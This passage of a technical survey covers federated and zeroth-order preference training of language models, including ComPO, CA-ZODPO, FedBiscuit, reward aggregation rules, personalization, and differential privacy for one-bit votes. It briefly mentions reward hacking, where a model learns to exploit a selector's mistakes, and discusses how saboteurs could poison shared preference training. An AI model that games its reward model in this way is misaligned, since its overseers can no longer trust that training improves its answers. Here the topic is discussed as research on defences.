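The last column shows the best of five runs, as Chen and colleagues state in the 2025 version. For Mistral 7B Instruct, the average was 25.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. Using this average, the lead over DPO on all pairs shrinks from 2.0 points to 0.9. Testing 5,400 directions per step instead of 1,600 raised the average to 26.5%.

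ComPO also added 0.8 to 2.1 points to three models already trained with SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, and 0.6 to 1.7 points to three newer models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. Another version of ComPO takes smaller steps when the policy's own answers show it drifting from the reference, and repeats pairs that passed the 20% threshold. These changes raised the total gain on the newer models to between 1.3 and 4.3 points.

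On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that doesn't correct for answer length, Mistral 7B Instruct scored lower with ComPO than with DPO alone (10.5% against 14.4%), perhaps because its answers were shorter with ComPO. With GPT-4.1 as the judge and more directions per step, ComPO scored slightly higher.

Every ComPO run started from a model that gradient-based preference training had already aligned. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, DPO contributed 8.9 points and ComPO 2.9. The results are good evidence that one-bit tests on stored pairs can refine an aligned model, but not that such tests could replace DPO.

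### CA-ZODPO's guided perturbations

Huang and Galatolo (2026), in *Contrastive Activation-Guided Zeroth-Order Preference Optimisation for Memory-Efficient LLM Alignment*, tested that replacement. They started from a model trained only on example answers and minimised the DPO loss without backpropagation. Their method, CA-ZODPO, uses the preference pair to choose more promising perturbations than the fully random ones in MeZO, the obvious method.

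The idea builds on *AGZO* (2026), a method for ordinary fine-tuning. A linear layer multiplies its input activations by a weight matrix $W$. Each row of the gradient for $W$ is a weighted sum of those activations, so a perturbation outside their span is wasted. CA-ZODPO subtracts the rejected answer's activations from the preferred answer's and finds the few directions that account for most of the difference. With these directions as the columns of a matrix $A$, the perturbation is

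$$\Delta=\frac{1}{\sqrt r}\,R\,A^\top,$$

where $R$ is random and $r$ is the number of directions. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and $r=4$, the search covers 16,384 dimensions instead of 16.8 million.

The DPO gradient combines the activations of both answers, each with its own error signal, so it can lie outside the span of their differences. Subtracting the activations therefore does not follow from the gradient formula. One likely advantage of subtraction is that it cancels the activations of the shared prompt, which are identical if the prompts are aligned, and leaves only those of the answers.

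### MeZO lost to its starting model

Huang and Galatolo used Qwen2.5-1.5B and Anthropic's HH-RLHF preference data. They first fine-tuned the model on the preferred answers and used the result as both the starting model and the reference. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, compared pairs of answers to 500 held-out prompts, judging each pair in both orders. Inconsistent verdicts counted as ties. The "unsubtracted version" in the table is CA-ZODPO with directions taken from both answers' activations without subtracting one from the other.

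| Comparison | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeZO against the starting model | 25.8% | 36.8% | 37.4% |
| Unsubtracted version against the starting model | 30.6% | 37.8% | 31.6% |
| CA-ZODPO against the starting model | 34.6% | 36.8% | 28.6% |
| DPO with backpropagation against the starting model | 26.6% | 55.0% | 18.4% |
| CA-ZODPO against DPO with backpropagation | 34.2% | 32.8% | 33.0% |
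| CA-ZODPO against MeZO | 40.8% | 32.0% | 27.2% |

MeZO lost by too much for chance to be a likely explanation. The evidence that CA-ZODPO improves on the starting model is weaker. It won 173 comparisons and lost 143, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in ten if the two models were equally good. Its lead was clearer with a smaller judge, at 34.2% wins to 26.4% losses. CA-ZODPO beat the version that doesn't subtract activations by only 35.4% to 31.8%, a gap that chance would produce about one time in three, so it is uncertain whether the subtraction helps.

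CA-ZODPO also had more settings to tune (the search covered 144 combinations, against 9 for MeZO), so part of its lead could come from a luckier choice. Its perturbations still look better, since they beat MeZO decisively in the direct comparison.

MeZO's training loss was sometimes lower than CA-ZODPO's, but its answers were worse. A lower DPO loss on stored pairs does not guarantee better answers, and a device that votes according to this loss cannot detect whether the answers have improved.

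### Memory and computation

With texts of 2,048 tokens in batches of four, peak memory was 11.08 GB for CA-ZODPO, 10.65 GB for MeZO and 26.94 GB for DPO with backpropagation. The advantage is smaller for short texts because backpropagation stores fewer activations, and at 128 tokens it needed 17.27 GB. The saved memory allows larger batches, which make the loss difference less noisy. With texts of 256 tokens in batches of 32, backpropagation exceeded the graphics card's 48 GB, while CA-ZODPO needed 29.35 GB.

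ComPO needed about 23 GB of memory per graphics card for Llama 3 8B. DPO needed 77 GB for the same model, but on different hardware, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.

None of these programs would fit on a phone with 8 GB of memory, although Song and Tang's backpropagation program does fit with shorter texts. There are other ways to save memory besides removing backpropagation, and some may be more effective.

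CA-ZODPO does not save much computation per step either, because it makes three forward passes, one to find the directions and two to measure the loss. Backpropagation makes one forward and one backward pass, which together take about as much computation. ComPO needs far more, with 160,000 perturbation tests for 100 pairs. At the reported speed of 600 tests in 50 seconds, these would take 30 graphics cards 3.7 hours. The layers below the output layer never change, so a phone could avoid most of this work by running them once per pair, storing the result and repeating only the last multiplication.

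Low numerical precision is another obstacle on small devices. In the 16-bit format that Huang and Galatolo used, a weight near 0.02 can change only in steps of about 0.00012. Two of the three perturbation sizes they tried, 0.00005 and 0.0001, are smaller than that. Rounding can therefore erase or distort perturbations and small updates.

### Stored pairs and fresh verdicts

ComPO and CA-ZODPO measure how a perturbation changes the probability of answers that people or an AI have already compared. In Par-S²ZPO, both policies produce new attempts for every comparison, and a human panel judges them. Both approaches produce a single bit, but they require different resources and miss different things.

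Stored pairs save much human effort. If each of ComPO's 160,000 tests required a new judgment, a thousand users making five judgments a day would need 32 days. Stored pairs also allow much smaller perturbations. In one test on Llama 3 8B, a ComPO update made the preferred answer 3% more likely and the rejected one 10% less likely. A computer can measure these changes exactly, but a person reading a few new answers from each policy would probably not notice them. Par-S²ZPO needs perturbations large enough for people to notice.

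Scoring a stored answer also takes fewer forward passes than generating a new one. The model can process all the tokens of a stored answer in a single pass, while generation takes one pass per token.

Fresh verdicts have the advantage of covering the policy's own answers. Stored answers usually come from other models, and a policy can assign them the right probabilities while getting worse at writing its own. MeZO's low loss and poor answers may be an example of this. A panel would also notice if probability had moved from both stored answers to a harmful third one, provided that answer appeared in the sample.

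### One-bit federated DPO, a construction

FeedSign's voting step can be combined naturally with the DPO loss, though no published work appears to test the resulting method. Each device computes the DPO loss on a batch of its stored pairs at $\theta+\epsilon z$ and at $\theta-\epsilon z$, where $z$ is the shared perturbation, and votes for the side with the lower loss. Everything else works as in FeedSign.

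With one pair per batch, the vote becomes very simple. Define the gap between the two answers as

$$G(\theta)=\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l|x).$$

The DPO margin is $\beta$ times the difference between this gap and the reference model's gap, which stays constant. The loss falls whenever the margin rises, so the device votes for whichever side has the larger $G$, without needing $\beta$ or the reference model.

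The drawback is that nothing then keeps the policy near the reference. With several pairs per batch, the reference regains some influence because it helps set each pair's weight in the device's loss.

Suppose three phones hold one pair each:

| Phone | Gap at $\theta+\epsilon z$ | Gap at $\theta-\epsilon z$ | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.10 | forwards |
| 2 | −0.40 | −0.45 | forwards |
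| 3 | 0.20 | 0.90 | backwards |

The model moves forwards by two votes to one, although the average gap is 0.15 smaller on that side. This is the same failure as in signSGD. If a device uses all its pairs every time, its vote contains no sampling error, and the remaining errors come from differences between users.

Communication would be negligible, at 2,500 bytes in each direction for 20,000 steps, not counting packet overhead. But at the speed that Song and Tang measured on an iPhone, computing those steps with two answers each would take about two and a half days for a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

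The centralized results make success doubtful. This construction is MeZO on the DPO loss with the slope reduced to its sign, and MeZO made the model worse even with full slopes, batches of 128 pairs and no disagreement between devices. It would be sensible to first run the one-bit version centrally on Huang and Galatolo's data. If the resulting model were worse than the starting model, a federated test would be pointless.

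ComPO suggests a safer variant that only refines an already aligned model. Each device could test 1,600 shared directions on the output layer and send the results as 200 bytes. This would reduce delays, since devices would exchange messages once per 1,600 tests instead of after every test.

However, a majority vote would not work well with ComPO's two-part test, because most directions fail the test. If five devices each pass a direction independently with probability 0.25, a majority passes it only 10% of the time. With a hundred devices, a majority would almost never pass it. The server should instead return the number of devices that passed each direction, which takes seven bits per direction for a hundred devices.

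### Why a seed cannot reproduce a guided perturbation

Guidance is the obvious improvement to the one-bit construction, since it made the difference between losing and winning in Huang and Galatolo's test, but it is difficult to add. Every device can generate one part of CA-ZODPO's perturbation, the random matrix $R$, from a shared seed, but the other part, $A$, depends on the activations of the device's own pairs. Two phones with the same seed would test different perturbations, so their votes would not be comparable. The server also could not apply the winning direction, because it would not know $A$.

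Sending $A$ would undo the savings in communication. For Mistral 7B with four directions per layer input, $A$ contains 3.4 million numbers, or 6.8 MB at 16 bits. That is more than signSGD uploads for a rank-16 adapter, and CA-ZODPO computes a new $A$ at every step. The activations could also reveal something about the private answers they were computed from.

Existing methods avoid the problem by taking the guidance from something other than the device's private data:

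- **Public data.** In *CooperLLM* (2026), a cloud server trains on public data with backpropagation, derives guided perturbations and sends them to the devices. This increases download traffic, and public data may be a poor guide to private preferences.
- **The record of past updates.** *Converge Faster, Talk Less* estimates the curvature for each weight from the squares of earlier shared updates. Every device can rebuild these from the seeds and slopes it has already received.
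- **A smaller set of weights.** *Mitigating Non-IID Drift in Zeroth-Order Federated LLM Fine-Tuning with Transferable Sparsity* (2025) perturbs only a sparse subset of the weights. If all devices use the same subset, a seed is enough.
- **A few numbers per adapter.** *ESSA* (2025) searches only over the singular values of the adapter's matrices, which set the strength of their main directions. It needs to communicate only seeds and rewards, but it requires a reward for newly generated answers.

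The second approach does not work with sign compression. When the update is the slope times $z$, its square depends on the size of the slope, which contains information about the loss. Sign compression reduces the update to plus or minus $z$, and its square is then the same however the devices vote. To use this approach, the devices would have to send the full slope, which takes 32 bits instead of one.

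A shared set of public preference pairs may be the most practical option for one-bit DPO. Each device could download the pairs once, compute the same $A$ from them and combine it with $R$ from the shared seed. The private pairs would then determine only the vote. However, every phone would have to compute identical activations, which is hard to guarantee across different chips. The server could instead compute $A$ and send it every hundred steps, for an average of 68 KB per step. It is unclear whether directions taken from other people's preferences would help as much as those taken from the user's own.

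## FedBiscuit and other ways to combine users who disagree

A sign vote counts users but ignores how much each one cares, so a majority with mild preferences can overrule a minority with far more at stake. *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces FedBiscuit, in which the server first groups users with similar preferences. Other methods change how the server combines users' rewards, or give each user a partly private model.

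### Training a small judge

FedBiscuit extends a simpler method, FedBis, in which phones never train the main language model. They train a selector, a smaller language model that reads a prompt with two answers and outputs "A" or "B" for the better one:

1. Each device stores its owner's preference pairs in both orders, so that the selector cannot learn to favour a position.
2. In each round, the server sends the selector to a few devices. They train it as an ordinary classifier, and the server averages the results as in FedAvg.
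3. After the last round, the main model writes several answers to each of the server's own prompts, and the selector labels the better answer in every pair.
4. The server trains the main model with DPO on these labels.

The selector can be small (0.5 billion parameters in some of the tests), and the phone doesn't need a copy of the main model. Wu and colleagues expect a selector to need much less computation than a reward model, which processes the two answers separately. The saving depends on how long the prompt is compared with the answers, because a selector reads the prompt once for both. It uses nearly half as much memory as a reward model for a long post with two short summaries, but about the same amount for a short question with two long answers.

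One-bit votes may be better suited to training FedBis's selector than to training the language model with DPO. The selector learns by classification, the kind of task on which FeedSign has worked. DPO runs on a server with plenty of memory, so it wouldn't need zeroth-order training, which made the language model worse when Huang and Galatolo tested it on the DPO loss.

### Grouping users

A single selector learns one set of preferences for all users. FedBiscuit trains three or five selectors, which share a base model but have separate LoRA adapters. Each selector first trains for 50 rounds on randomly chosen devices. The server then sends all the selectors to every device, and each device reports how well each selector predicts its owner's choices. The server assigns each device to its best selector but keeps the groups equal in size by moving excess devices to their next-best selector. Each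 group then trains its own selector, and the server reassigns the devices in the same way every 50 or 100 rounds.

The selectors label new answers by majority vote. Wu and colleagues chose this partly to prevent reward hacking, in which a language model learns to exploit a selector's mistakes. Those mistakes are harder to exploit when several selectors vote.

The vote can still overrule a minority that has its own selector. If a third of the users fill one of three groups, the other two selectors can outvote theirs two to one. Smaller minorities may not get their own selector. If 10 of 100 users have unusual tastes and the three groups are equal in size, those 10 share a selector with about 23 other users and make up only 30% of their group.

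Sorting also adds traffic. In the tests with 200 devices, ten devices took part in each of 500 rounds, for a total of 5,000 selector downloads. With three selectors, the schedule includes four sortings of 600 downloads each, which raises the total by 48%. Every device has to be online for the sorting, not just the ten in that round.

### Results on summaries and questions

Wu and colleagues built two federated data sets. The first contains 92,858 comparisons of summaries, made by 53 paid workers, each treated as one device. The second contains 260,814 pairs of Reddit answers ranked by votes, divided among 200 simulated devices with different mixes of topics. To test summarization, an AI judge compared the model's summaries of 6,553 posts with human ones. To test question answering, GPT-4 Turbo compared the model's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4's. The table shows win rates with a selector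 based on Gemma 2B.

| Method | Summaries, Gemma 2B | Summaries, Llama 2 7B | Questions, Gemma 2B | Questions, Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 67.3% | 76.8% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| FedAvg, supervised | 28.7% | 28.2% | 1.9% | 3.9% |
| Federated DPO | 49.0% | 77.0% | 3.3% | 5.0% |
| FedBis | 77.3% | 86.2% | 4.6% | 5.3% |
| FedBiscuit, 3 selectors | 83.8% | 91.3% | 4.0% | 5.6% |
| FedBiscuit, 5 selectors | 83.1% | 89.9% | 3.9% | 5.4% |

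FedBis and FedBiscuit clearly beat federated DPO on summaries. Wu and colleagues write that every baseline scored at least 20% below the starting model, but federated DPO with Llama 2 matched it. They suggest that federated DPO does worse because its stored answers differ from the model's own, whereas a selector can judge answers the model has just written. FedBis and FedBiscuit also had about 43,000 extra prompts on the server, which may explain part of the gap. A larger selector was not always better. With FedBis, the 0.5-billion-parameter selector raised Gemma's win rate on summaries to 86.7%, higher than with either larger selector.

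The evidence for grouping is much weaker. FedBiscuit with three selectors beat FedBis in only 5 of 12 comparisons across all selectors, models and prompt sets. On questions, most differences were about as large as the reported uncertainty.

Neither data set contains much of the disagreement that grouping is meant to handle. Wu and colleagues point out that the workers who compared summaries met regularly to agree on standards. The Reddit devices differed in topic, and each label already combined many readers' votes. A single AI judge also cannot show whether each group of users liked the answers it got.

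### Combining rewards on the server

Devices can also send scores instead of weights. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) compared four ways to combine these scores. It used 2,554 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes Surveys and treated each country as one device. A Gemma model with 2 billion parameters predicted how a typical group would rank the options or how likely it was to choose each one. Each device compared the prediction with a small model of its own country's answers and returned a score. The server combined the scores into one reward and trained Gemma with PPO.

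The upload is one number per prediction, regardless of the size of the language model. The four rules differ in what the server does with these numbers:

- **Average:** every group counts equally.
- **Minimum:** the reward is the lowest group's score.
- **Maximum:** the reward is the highest group's score.
- **Adaptive:** groups with low scores in the past get more weight.

In the adaptive rule, group $g$ has score $r_g$, past score $h_g$ and weight $\alpha_g$ proportional to $e^{(1-h_g)/0.1}$. With $N$ groups, the reward is

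$$\log\Big(\frac1N\sum_g e^{\alpha_g r_g}\Big),$$

which behaves much like a weighted average. A group with a past score of 0.6 gets 20 times the weight of a group with 0.9. If the groups' scores are already similar, the server uses the plain average instead.

Srewa and colleagues measure fairness for each question as $1/(1+c^2)$, where $c$ is the standard deviation of the groups' scores divided by their mean. This index measures how equal the scores are, not how high they are. Two groups that both score 0.2 get a perfect 1, while two groups that score 0.5 and 0.9 get 0.92, although both are better off. The lowest group score is a more useful measure of whether a minority is being neglected.

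The table shows results for the ranking task. With four options, a model earns 4 points for getting the first position right, 3 for the second, 2 for the third and 1 for the fourth, and the total is divided by 10. Each cell gives fairness, the average score and the lowest group's score. The columns show which reward the devices used in training: this position score, Kendall's rank correlation, or 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 otherwise.

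| Rule | Position score | Rank correlation | Perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0.95 / 0.61 / 0.45 | 0.81 / 0.47 / 0.42 | 0.89 / 0.53 / 0.42 |
| Average | 0.92 / 0.58 / 0.47 | 0.82 / 0.48 / 0.40 | 0.90 / 0.53 / 0.44 |
| Minimum | 0.91 / 0.53 / 0.44 | 0.81 / 0.46 / 0.41 | 0.83 / 0.49 / 0.41 |
| Maximum | 0.92 / 0.54 / 0.45 | 0.88 / 0.53 / 0.44 | 0.91 / 0.54 / 0.44 |

Supervised training alone gave 0.87 / 0.50 / 0.41. Srewa and colleagues recommend the adaptive rule with the position score, which had the highest fairness and average score. They also say it gave the best result for the worst-served group, but it never came first on that measure. Their text gives that group's score as 0.61, which is the average score in their table. The correct figure is 0.45, below the 0.47 from plain averaging.

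The maximum rule, which is expected to neglect minorities, did best or tied for best on all three measures in two of the three columns. The minimum rule, designed to protect the worst-served group, hardly helped that group. Most differences are small, and the table gives no margins of error, so the results do not establish a ranking of the rules. The countries may agree too much for the choice of rule to matter. Srewa and colleagues concede that their survey data may be easier to reconcile than more hostile disagreements.

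### When the vote and the average disagree

Suppose 60% of users gain 0.2 from answer A and nothing from answer B, while the other 40% gain 1.0 from B and nothing from A. A wins a vote by 60 to 40, but B has the higher average gain, at $0.4\times1.0=0.40$ against $0.6\times0.2=0.12$. The minimum rule gives a tie, because some users gain nothing whichever answer is chosen. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) proposes minimising the largest regret, meaning the most that any group loses by not getting its favourite. That rule picks B, since the largest regret is 0.2 with B and 1.0 with A.

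The vote picks A only if users reliably choose the answer that is better for them. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a user with a lead of 0.2 chooses A just 55% of the time, and a user with a lead of 1.0 for B chooses A 27% of the time. If every user makes one choice, A gets

$$0.6\times0.55+0.4\times0.27=44\%$$

of the votes, and B wins. Strong preferences produce more consistent choices, so single noisy votes still contain some information about strength. That information disappears when a device combines many choices before it votes. If each user made 201 such comparisons and the phone sent only the majority, A would get 55% of the votes. More data on each device therefore makes a one-bit vote less sensitive to how much people care.

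Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, favour signs because they want a reward model that ranks answers by the population's average gain, not because signs save bandwidth. The usual method fits one Bradley-Terry reward to everyone's choices, and they show that this gives too little weight to users with strong preferences. These users already choose so consistently that an even stronger preference would barely change the fitted reward.

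Their estimator changes the loss to count only whether the reward model orders a pair as the user did, ignoring the size of the predicted lead. They prove that this recovers the average ranking if users' preferences are symmetric around the average, meaning that for every user who likes A more than average, another likes it less than average by the same amount. Under that condition, the answer with the higher average gain also gets more than half of the choices, even when choices are noisy.

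In a simulation based on real people's data and run without the symmetry assumption, the estimator disagreed with the population's average preference on 8% of pairs, compared with 12% for the usual method. The angle between the estimated and true preference directions fell from 63° to 41°. However, the estimator learns more slowly. Its proven error bound shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes eight times as much data.

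Without symmetry, the Sign Estimator can fail as badly as any vote. In one of Aouad and colleagues' examples, 70% of users prefer one option by 1, and the rest strongly prefer the other. If the strong preference is 10, the first option's average lead is $0.7-3=-2.3$, yet it gets 51% of the choices. The usual method picks the first option. The Sign Estimator would too, because it follows the majority on each pair. Aouad and colleagues use the example only against the usual method.

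So neither the vote nor the average is right in general. The average requires a common scale for measuring different people's gains, which their choices alone don't provide, and it rewards users who exaggerate. A vote needs no such scale, but it counts a slight preference as much as a serious need. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* also favours the average across types of user when there is a single policy, and concludes that finding it requires extra information about the people who gave the feedback.

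Response time could supply some of that information. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues show that response times can make the average preference recoverable in a model where people decide faster when their preference is stronger. A phone could easily record the time, but a user who was interrupted would look undecided. The phone can also link choices made by the same person and estimate the strength of their preferences from how consistent those choices are. This works only if everyone is equally careful, because a careless user with a strong preference looks the same as a careful user with a weak one.

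### Private adapters and user types

In the 60/40 example, giving each user their favourite answer would produce an average gain of $0.12+0.40=0.52$, more than any single answer can achieve. Three methods from 2026 attempt this by personalising part of the model.

*FedPDPO* (Zhu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) keeps the base model frozen and shares one LoRA adapter, which the server averages as usual. Each device also has a private output layer, a private reward model that adds to the DPO margin during training, and a small private adapter that feeds both. The device trains the private parts first, then the shared adapter.

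The tests used DistilGPT-2 and measured how often the policy gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. With film reviews split among ten devices, FedPDPO reached 85.2%, compared with 76.5% for federated DPO and 80.4% for the best other personalized method. When three devices each had a different kind of data (factual questions, Python code and general instructions), FedPDPO averaged 73.4%, federated DPO 68.3% and the best other personalized method 70.6%. The ranking was the same with a model of 1.1 billion parameters. The main comparison has no device that trains alone, so it does not show how much users gain from sharing the adapter. The three-device test also provides little evidence about users who want opposite answers to the same prompt, because its devices differ in the kind of data they hold.

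The private parts add nothing to the upload, but they use memory. Mistral 7B's output layer alone takes up 262 MB at 16 bits. Its gradient and Adam's running averages bring that to about 1 GB during training, three times as much as a rank-16 adapter. Sign compression could still shrink the shared adapter's upload, and the private parts might correct some of the resulting errors.

pFedDPO reverses the usual division. In Jiang and Sarkar (2026), in *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters*, the LoRA adapter stays private, while every device trains the whole base model and uploads all of its changes. They correctly state that this takes no more traffic than federated DPO on the full model. But for a model of 7 billion parameters, each upload would take hours, which rules the method out on a phone connection.

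Jiang and Sarkar's bound replaces the difference between devices' gradients, $\kappa^2$, with the difference that remains after each adapter has adjusted to its user. In tests on five devices with 120 pairs each, the measured difference fell from about 1,500 to between 150 and 200, though they acknowledge that part of the fall reflects general training progress. Accuracy averaged about 80%, close to that of ordinary federated DPO, but they measured it on the training pairs, so it doesn't show how well the models would predict new choices.

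*Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (Koo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces FedVPA-GP, which builds on FedBiscuit's selector. Each user has a type instead of private weights. The type is a list of 32 numbers that the device infers from the differences between chosen and rejected answers. The server groups similar types and pushes the groups apart, so that users do not all end up with the same type. Devices with little data can also use information from users with similar types. Finally, the server trains one language model that takes the user's type as an extra input.

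In the experiments, half the devices had only pairs about helpfulness, and the other half had only pairs about harmlessness. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained Gemma 2B model to a frozen baseline.

| Method | Helpful, 10 devices | Harmless, 10 devices | Helpful, 100 devices | Harmless, 100 devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated DPO | 52.3% | 83.1% | 41.2% | 75.3% |
| FedBiscuit | 51.7% | 82.5% | 43.4% | 76.1% |
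| FedVPA-GP | 73.2% | 96.3% | 60.2% | 92.5% |

FedVPA-GP also worked for new users, whose types it inferred without further training. Win rates for these users were 63.2% for helpfulness and 91.2% for harmlessness, two to three points lower than for users who had taken part in training. With a smaller model and only 20% of devices in the helpfulness group, FedVPA-GP reached 64.9% on helpfulness, compared with 44.2% for FedBiscuit.

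The method adds little overhead. With a selector of 494 million parameters, the new parts have 0.9 million parameters, each round takes 18% longer than in federated DPO, and the type adds 256 bytes to an upload of several megabytes. However, the server receives each user's type, which may itself be sensitive.

These are the strongest results for personalization on real preference data, but the published formula does not explain them. The formula adjusts the selector's scores for "A" and "B" using only the user's type. If a user's type is fixed, the adjustment is the same for every pair, so it can favour the first or second position but not harmless answers over helpful ones. The code may differ from the formula. The test was also unusually simple, with two known types of user and the number of groups set to two.

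Personalization cannot settle every disagreement. A household robot has to behave the same way for everyone in the room, and a user's preference for dangerous instructions affects other people. Koo and colleagues also warn that a highly personal model could reinforce its user's harmful biases.

### Unusual users and hostile ones

Saboteurs can still manipulate any shared part of the model. As with signSGD, the server cannot tell apart a saboteur who swaps the answers in every pair and an honest user with the opposite preferences.

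We can't even tell from pooled choices how many users dissent. If 80% of all choices favour A, everyone might prefer A by 1.4, or 90% of users might prefer A by 2 and 10% prefer B by 2. Those 10% could be a minority or attackers. *Position*, a paper on alignment with diverse groups, argues that no amount of pooled comparison data can separate the size of the groups from what each group wants.

In a federation, the server can at least detect that the same device keeps disagreeing. It could also send test pairs on which nearly all honest people agree, such as a clear answer and a string of nonsense. These would expose a crude saboteur who reverses every choice without flagging an honest user with unusual politics. But a careful attacker would answer the test pairs normally and lie only about the topic they want to influence.

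Most defences against attackers therefore also reduce the influence of minorities. If the server discards outliers, it ignores honest users with rare preferences. If it gives dissatisfied users more weight, as Srewa and colleagues' adaptive rule does, an attacker can gain influence just by claiming to be dissatisfied. In Par-S²ZPO, a single device controls its whole block regardless of other users' preferences.

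FedBiscuit's groups can make an attack easier. If each selector follows the majority of its group, attackers need more than half of the users in two out of three groups, or just over a third of all users. In a direct vote against unanimous honest users, they would need more than half of all users. Attackers would have to spread themselves over the right groups, but they could try to do this by misreporting their losses, since the server assigns groups using the losses each device reports.

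FedDetox instead filters training data on the device. This suits honest users whose data contain unsafe material, because the filter can remove it before training without the server seeing the text. It does much less against a hostile user, who controls the phone and can switch the filter off. A content filter also cannot detect an insincere choice between two harmless answers. And someone has to decide what counts as unsafe, so too broad a definition could remove a minority's legitimate views before they reach any vote. Secure hardware could prove to the server that the filter was running, but not that the user's choices were sincere.

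## POPri and PrivDPO, which add a formal privacy guarantee

Keeping data on the phone does not limit what an observer can work out from the phone's messages or from the finished model. Differential privacy sets such a limit by adding randomness. A randomized procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two data sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one protected unit, and any set $E$ of possible outputs,

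$$P[M(D)\in E]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(D')\in E]+\delta.$$

Suppose $\delta=0$ and an observer initially thinks that two possibilities are equally likely. After seeing the output, the observer can be at most 62% sure of the right one at $\varepsilon=0.5$, 73% at $\varepsilon=1$ and 99.9% at $\varepsilon=7$. A positive $\delta$ allows a small chance that this guarantee fails. When training uses the same data repeatedly, the $\varepsilon$ values add up, so ten steps at $\varepsilon=1$ can give a total of $\varepsilon=10$. Further processing of a private output does not weaken the guarantee, as long as it does not use the data again.

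The strength of the guarantee also depends on the protected unit. If the unit is one label, an observer may know the prompt and both answers but cannot be sure which answer the user chose. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) gives the example of a 35-year-old software engineer in the Bay Area who asks a chatbot about switching drugs for early-onset Parkinson's disease. Hiding only this user's choice between two answers would protect very little. If the unit is one record, the guarantee also covers the prompt and the answers. If it is one user, the guarantee covers everything on the device. When each of a user's 100 records is protected at $\varepsilon=1$, the total $\varepsilon$ for that user may be 100, which is no real protection.

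A model trained with ordinary DPO can leak information about its training data, even to an attacker who has access only to the finished model. Yang, Liu and Li (2026), in *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization*, trained a model with 2 billion parameters and then tried to identify which preference pairs had been used in training. Their attack ranked a random training pair above a random unused pair 80% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Adding training pairs that favour discretion lowered this to about 60%, but this doesn't guarantee protection against a better attack.

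### Why one bit per step is not private

In FeedSign, which sends one bit per training step, a vote based on a single DPO pair can reveal the user's choice. Using more pairs per vote delays the leak but does not prevent it, because the server knows the model and every perturbation.

Suppose a phone has 100 preference pairs and uses all of them for each vote. For pair $i$, let $a_i$ be the rate at which the perturbation makes the first answer more likely relative to the second. The server can compute $a_i$ if it has both answers. Let $s_i$ be $+1$ if the user chose the first answer and $-1$ otherwise. Near the start of training, the phone's vote is the sign of $\sum_i s_i a_i$. To guess $s_i$, the server multiplies each vote by that step's $a_i$ and adds up the results. If the pairs have perpendicular gradients of equal length, the guess after $T$ votes on $m$ pairs is right with probability

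$$\Phi\big(0.80\sqrt{T/m}\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 100 pairs, that is 79% after 100 votes and 99.4% after 1,000. Real gradients overlap, which makes this simple attack less accurate, but a training run of 20,000 steps gives an attacker plenty of votes to work with.

### Randomized response on a vote

Randomized response is the simplest way to protect a bit. The device sends its true vote with probability $e^\varepsilon/(e^\varepsilon+1)$, which is 0.731 at $\varepsilon=1$, and the opposite vote otherwise. The guarantee covers all the user's data, but only for that one vote.

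The noise shrinks the expected lead of the majority to 46% of its true size. Small groups suffer most:

| Devices | True votes | Chance that the noisy majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 to 0 | 87.6% |
| 5 | 3 to 2 | 60.3% |
| 1,000 | 600 to 400 | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 510 to 490 | 62.9% |

Even a thousand devices would often choose wrongly, because their votes on a random direction are often closer to 510 against 490 than to 600 against 400.

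The accumulated privacy loss is the bigger problem. At $\varepsilon=1$ per vote, 20,000 votes add up to a bound of $\varepsilon=20{,}000$. The advanced composition theorem gives a tighter bound, which grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps when each step's loss is small. Under this bound, keeping the total at $\varepsilon=1$ with $\delta=10^{-6}$ limits each vote to $\varepsilon\approx0.0013$, so a device sends its true vote only 50.03% of the time. If a thousand devices all agreed, their combined vote would be right only 50.8% of the time. Reaching 84% would take about 2.4 million unanimous devices.

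Hiding the individual votes from the server helps a great deal. With secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the total, the devices can share the work of adding noise. For the same 20,000 steps and the same guarantee, the total needs noise with a standard deviation of about 1,200 votes. If a thousand devices voted unanimously, the noisy total would have the correct sign 80% of the time. In Cai and colleagues' wireless version of FeedSign, the devices add artificial noise to the radio noise already in their combined signal.

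### Private signs

The same idea works for signSGD with majority vote, which sends one bit per parameter. Jin and colleagues designed a private version of their stochastic signs, called dp-sign. A device sends a plus for gradient entry $g$ with probability $\Phi(g/s)$, which is equivalent to adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation $s$ and then taking the sign. The noise level is

$$s=\frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)},$$

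where $\Delta$ is the furthest that changing one data point can move the gradient. Since the noisy gradient is already private, taking its signs costs nothing. The guarantee covers one data point in one message.

This is hard for a large adapter. Suppose a device computes the DPO gradient of one pair and shortens it to length 1. Swapping the two answers at zero margin reverses the gradient, so $\Delta=2$. At $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$, the formula gives a noise level of 9.7. A typical entry of a gradient with 40 million entries is about 0.00016, so each sign is right only 50.0007% of the time. Averaging over 100 pairs before adding noise makes $\Delta$ 100 times smaller and raises this to at most 50.07%. The update still moves every weight by a full step, in an almost random direction.

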